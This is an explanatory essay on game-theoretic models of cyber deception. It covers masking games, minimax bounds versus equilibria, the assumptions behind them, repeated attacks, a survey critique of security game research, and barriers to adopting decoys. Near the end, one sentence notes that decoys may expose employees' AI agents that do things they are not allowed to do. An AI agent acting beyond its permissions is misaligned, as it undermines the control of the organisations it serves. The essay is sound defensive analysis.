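| Minimax bound | L(d*, a) ≤ v | Every attacker response a in the model |
| Equilibrium | Neither player gains by changing its strategy | Every change by one player while the other keeps to its strategy |
| Optimum against one attacker | L(d*, a₀) ≤ L(d, a₀) | Every defender strategy d in the model, but only the attacker strategy a₀ |
| Simulation average | The average loss was x | The networks, attackers and random draws in the simulation |

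A claim is stronger if it holds for more kinds of attacker behaviour, even if it allows a larger loss. Masks designed for a naive attacker who prefers W cut the loss to 3, but that figure holds only for that attacker. The bound of 6 is higher, but Schlenker and colleagues point out that it holds regardless of how much the attacker knows.

An equilibrium doesn't limit the defender's loss if the attacker does something unexpected. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which an intrusion detector decides whether to raise an alarm while an attacker decides whether to attack.

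| | Attacker attacks | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises alarm | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Detector stays silent | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the detector raises the alarm with probability 5/6, the attacker attacks with probability 1/5, and the defender loses 1 on average. At that alarm rate, the attacker does equally well by attacking or waiting, so it could just as well attack every time, and the defender would then lose 1.67 on average. If the detector always raised the alarm, the defender would lose exactly 1 whatever the attacker did. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are also minimax strategies, so a defender playing its equilibrium strategy would never lose more on average than it does in equilibrium.

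An optimum against one attacker is weaker than an equilibrium because it gives no reason to expect that attacker to keep behaving as assumed.

Simulation averages depend on what the researchers chose to simulate. Schlenker and colleagues averaged each result over 30 random networks. *Learning Generative Deception Strategies in Combinatorial Masking Games* reports that its learned masks did better than random masks, a greedy method and masks that ignore a device's real configuration. This result is a good reason to prefer the learned masks to those three alternatives, but it doesn't put an upper limit on what a cleverer attacker could gain.

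### What a minimax bound takes for granted

A minimax bound is a theorem about a model. It applies to a real network only if the model includes everything the attacker can do, the payoffs are right, the disguises work in practice, and the defender can carry out the resulting strategy.

The bound still holds if the model leaves out one of the defender's options, even if that option is a better defence, but leaving out one of the attacker's options can make the bound false. Leaving out an attacker's option that does no damage, such as walking away, does not affect the bound, so Turner and colleagues' objection that models ignore the decision to engage does not invalidate this kind of result. Collins and colleagues think a defender can reasonably list an attacker's options if the attacker uses only published vulnerabilities, because commercial scanners can find those. They consider a complete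 list incompatible with the idea of a stealthy, well-resourced attacker.

The payoffs for a minimax bound are easier to get right than those for an equilibrium, because the bound depends only on the defender's own losses, which a defender can measure more easily than an attacker's motives. Small errors also have a limited effect in the masking game, where the attacker's expected gain from each look is an average of machine values. If no value is wrong by more than 1, the true bound is at most 7 instead of 6.

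The equilibrium in the alarm example is much more sensitive to errors, because the alarm rate of 5/6 depends entirely on the attacker's payoffs. If an undetected attack is worth 6 to the attacker instead of 5, the alarm rate must be 6/7 to keep the attacker indifferent. At 5/6, the attacker attacks every time and the defender loses 1.67.

Disguises are the weakest point of the masking bound. In Schlenker and colleagues' example, a scan shows only a machine's operating system and web server. Machines A and B look identical because B misreports its web server, but they hold different files, which the modelled scan does not show. If the attacker has another scan that reveals something about the files, it can tell A from B and attack A. The attacker's gain then rises from 6 back to 10, the same as with no deception.

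The extra scan can help the attacker even if it is sometimes wrong. If it identifies A correctly with probability r, an attacker who follows it gains 10r on average, which is more than 6 when r exceeds 0.6.

Some tools can see through disguises. Lu, Wang and Zhao (2020), in *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security*, describe network tarpits, which make a network appear to contain many machines that aren't there, and Degreaser, a program that recognises tarpits from the packets they send. They advise defenders who face advanced attackers to consider side channels (indirect clues such as response times).

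Even with a perfect disguise, the bound assumes that the attacker is equally likely to choose any of the machines that look the same. An attacker who always picks the lowest address will hit A every time if A has that address. The defender can fix this by assigning addresses at random.

Finally, the defender has to carry out the strategy and keep it working. If a software update makes B report its real web server again, A stands out and the bound no longer holds. Randomised strategies are even harder to follow. Collins and colleagues found that models of moving target defence often give the share of time a system should spend in each configuration but not how often it should switch, so an administrator could not implement the strategy as given.

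Real deployments also go wrong in ways that no model includes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials of cyber deception with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. It warned that badly configured tools may miss threats, create a false sense of security and let attackers in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

### Multiple equilibria, ties and approximations

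Some games have several equilibria, and the theory may not predict which one will occur. In an invented example, a defender loses 2 if it monitors its decoys closely. If it monitors them lightly, it loses 1 against a noisy attacker and 6 against a careful one. The attacker prefers to be careful under close monitoring and noisy under light monitoring. Close monitoring with a careful attacker is therefore an equilibrium, and so is light monitoring with a noisy one. If the defender expects the second equilibrium and monitors lightly, but the attacker expects the first and is careful, the defender loses 6, more than in either equilibrium.

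Many Stackelberg results also depend on the usual rule that an attacker indifferent between actions takes the one best for the defender. Collins and colleagues define the equilibrium with the opposite rule. The choice of rule matters because a small error in the attacker's payoffs is enough to change its action when it is indifferent.

In the five-target patrol game, an honest defender with one patrol gets 18.6 by making all the targets equally attractive, so that the attacker goes to target 1. If an unguarded target 1 is really worth 7.5 to the attacker instead of 8, the attacker goes elsewhere and the defender gets −4. The defender could allow for an error of this size, and still get 15.9, by covering target 1 only 18 per cent of the time and sharing the rest of the patrol among the other targets. A defender who relies on a tie should therefore accept a slightly lower payoff to gain a margin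 of error.

Approximate algorithms cause different problems depending on which player's choices they approximate. Schlenker and colleagues' greedy method approximates the defender's choices, with no guaranteed limit on its error. But once it has chosen the masks, the defender can calculate the exact average value behind each look. The largest average is a valid bound for those masks, even if better masks exist.

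The defender can also check how much room is left for improvement. No arrangement of masks can get below the machines' average value, which is 5.33 in the three-machine network, so a defender who has reached 6 there could improve by at most 0.67.

Approximating the attacker's choices is more dangerous. If a learning program plays the attacker and misses a strong attack, the estimated loss is too low by an unknown amount. Defences tested only against learned attackers have this weakness.

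### One attack and many

The bound of 6 applies to the expected loss from one attack. A single attack can still cause a loss of 10, which matters to an organisation that could not survive a loss of that size. The model also covers only one attack, so it gives no bound on the total loss from several.

Multiplying the bound by the number of attacks doesn't work either, because attackers learn. Suppose the masks stay the same, the attacker sees the true value of whatever it hits, and every successful attack on a machine does the same damage again. The attacker first hits A or B, gaining 5 on average. It then knows which one is A and gains 10 from every later attack. After ten attacks its expected total is 95, but ten times the bound is 60.

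If each machine can be robbed only once, an attacker with two attempts does best to start with A or B. If it hits A, it takes C next, for a total of 16. If it hits B, it takes A next, for a total of 10. Its expected total is 13, still more than twice the bound. With three attempts it takes everything, so the masks make no difference.

Schlenker and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can attack several machines, but leave modelling this to later work. Ye and colleagues, whose game has many rounds, note that an attacker who could see exactly how the defender had previously masked the network could immediately work out every real configuration.

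Repetition may weaken a deception even if the attacker never learns a machine's value. *Cyber Deception* notes that people are more likely to detect a deception that involves repeated behaviour. Once they detect it, they are harder to deceive again, even in a new way. A defender who measures a decoy against first-time intruders should therefore expect it to work less well against those who return.

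### The good, the bad and the ugly

Collins and colleagues set out to explain why, as far as they know, hardly anyone uses game theory to make security decisions in practice. They judged the research by how well a model matches the real contest, and by whether a practitioner could obtain the information needed to solve the model and then use the solution.

The survey draws on Google Scholar searches for six topics, including honeypots, stealthy attacks and moving target defence. It uses the top 20 results of two searches per topic, one for work from 2017 to 2022 and one for highly cited work of any date. This produced 147 papers, of which 80 remained after removing duplicates and papers outside its scope. For each paper, the survey records who the players were, what they could do and what each had to know. It sorts its findings into good, bad and ugly, where "ugly" means that a problem needs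 substantial new research.

Every approach gave at least partial guidance, but the models were very similar. Of these, 76 per cent were limited to two players, and 79 per cent used a Nash equilibrium or a close relative as the solution. Most required the defender to know the attacker's possible actions and payoffs. None of the papers fully stated what each player had to know, so a practitioner may struggle even to find out what information a model needs.

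Collins and colleagues mainly criticise how researchers use equilibria. In economics, an equilibrium often predicts where players will end up after they adjust to each other, and nobody has to calculate it. In security, the defender is supposed to calculate the equilibrium in advance and then follow it. This calculation requires the attacker's payoffs, which the defender rarely knows. In the alarm example, the payoffs make a false alarm 20 per cent as bad as a missed attack, and they object that no real data support that ratio.

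This criticism is convincing for equilibria but applies only partly to minimax bounds, which can be calculated without knowing the attacker's payoffs. The objection about unknown actions applies to both.

The percentages describe security games in general, since Collins and colleagues treat honeypots as one part of moving target defence. They did not test any model against data from real attacks, so their review shows which assumptions are implausible but not how much harm those assumptions do. They also complain that the models make little use of what defenders learn about attackers from honeypots. Some deception models outside their search do use this information, such as Shinde and colleagues' adaptive honeypot.

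Collins and colleagues recommend that a model include a range of possible attackers, actions and payoffs, and let the defender learn which are real. They also want payoffs to come from existing standards, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. A range is better than a single guess, but it still has to include the real attacker.

In a survey of deception research, Lu and colleagues want a precise model of the adversary, including its knowledge, intentions and biases, but admit that such a model is usually specific to one individual and hard to generalise. In another survey, Zhu and colleagues note that one abstract kind of signalling game can represent many deception techniques but is hard to fit to a particular security problem, because it contains no specific technique.

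### Ranking policies without predicting attacks

A supporter of game models can reply that the models don't have to predict attacks to be useful. A model may still show which of two policies is better and which assumptions the answer depends on.

The three-machine network is a simple test of this reply. Suppose nobody knows the value, c, of machine C. If B shares a look with A, a fully informed attacker gains 5 or c, whichever is larger. If B shares a look with C, the attacker gains 10 or c/2, whichever is larger. Grouping B with A is therefore better whenever c is below 10. The defender only needs to know that C is worth less than A, which is much easier to determine than C's exact value of 6.

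The ranking also holds if the disguise fails, even though the figure of 6 was wrong. If a scan can tell A from B, the attacker gains 10 under either arrangement. If the scan is less accurate, grouping B with A is still at least as good as the alternative.

However, the ranking depends on the attacker, and grouping B with C is better against a naive attacker who prefers W. The model is still useful because it shows that the defender needs to know how many attackers are fully informed, although it cannot provide that number.

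Experiments give some support to the way game models rank defences. When Bhambri and colleagues replaced an expert's guesses with success rates from their hacking contest, the strategy their model recommended barely changed. But in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment with human attackers, computed masks had no clear advantage over random ones. A ranking is therefore most credible when it stays the same over the plausible range of assumptions, which a modeller has to check in each case.

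A model can also rank only the policies it contains. Most deception models compare ways of placing or disguising decoys, but a security manager has to decide whether to spend the next month on decoys or on software updates and better access controls.

### Why deception has seen limited use

Zeltser attributes the limited adoption of deception mainly to competition from controls that regulators, customers or insurers require. Security teams have treated deception as a "nice-to-have" and chosen the required controls over it. Where it has been adopted, it has mostly been in cheap, simple deployments or by organisations with mature security programmes.

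Upkeep is another obstacle. Zeltser quotes a Forrester analyst who said in 2018 that, for companies, deception is "just something else on their network that they have to deal with." In 2019 a Gartner analyst advised buyers to check vendors' claims about how many hours of maintenance their products need. Deception companies also struggled to survive on their own. In 2021 and 2022, larger firms bought four of the five vendors that one analyst had listed as the most promising. Some identity and data protection products now include those vendors' features.

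Zeltser sees reasons why AI could change this. It finds software flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and a decoy can reveal an intruder who came in through an unpatched flaw. Decoys may also slow automated attacks and expose employees' AI agents that do things they aren't allowed to do. But AI creates other urgent work for the same security teams, and he doubts deception will become mainstream this time either. He suggests adding decoys to projects that already have a team's attention, such as work on identity systems or AI agents.

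Opinions differ on how much deception costs. Chris Butera of CISA told Starks that decoys can be very cheap and that organisations can make their own honeytokens. In another essay, Zeltser argues that deception must be centrally managed and built into normal operations, so it may be practical only for mature, well-funded organisations. Both can be right, because planting a few fake credentials is much easier than maintaining a convincing false network.

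Some of the reluctance may come from unfamiliarity. SANS Institute's *Breaking Through Deception* (2025) surveyed only 20 security professionals, so the survey is at best a rough guide. Respondents rated perceived complexity as the largest barrier, at 3.95 out of 5, just ahead of lack of awareness at 3.90. The paper challenges the perception of complexity with a test in which a free honeypot program took under 30 minutes and 12 commands to set up. However, the test measured installation, while the analysts Zeltser quotes were worried about maintenance. Survey respondents thought regulatory incentives would do the most to encourage adoption, which fits Zeltser's point about requirements.

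It is also hard to show that deception works. Organisations in the NCSC's trials struggled to measure outcomes, and beginners lacked impartial advice and case studies. The SANS paper cites research in which organisations that used deception reduced the time attackers spent undetected from 277 days to 181. Such organisations may well have better security in other ways, so the decoys may not account for the whole reduction. Better data on outcomes would help managers decide whether decoys are worth the effort and let modellers replace invented payoffs with real ones.
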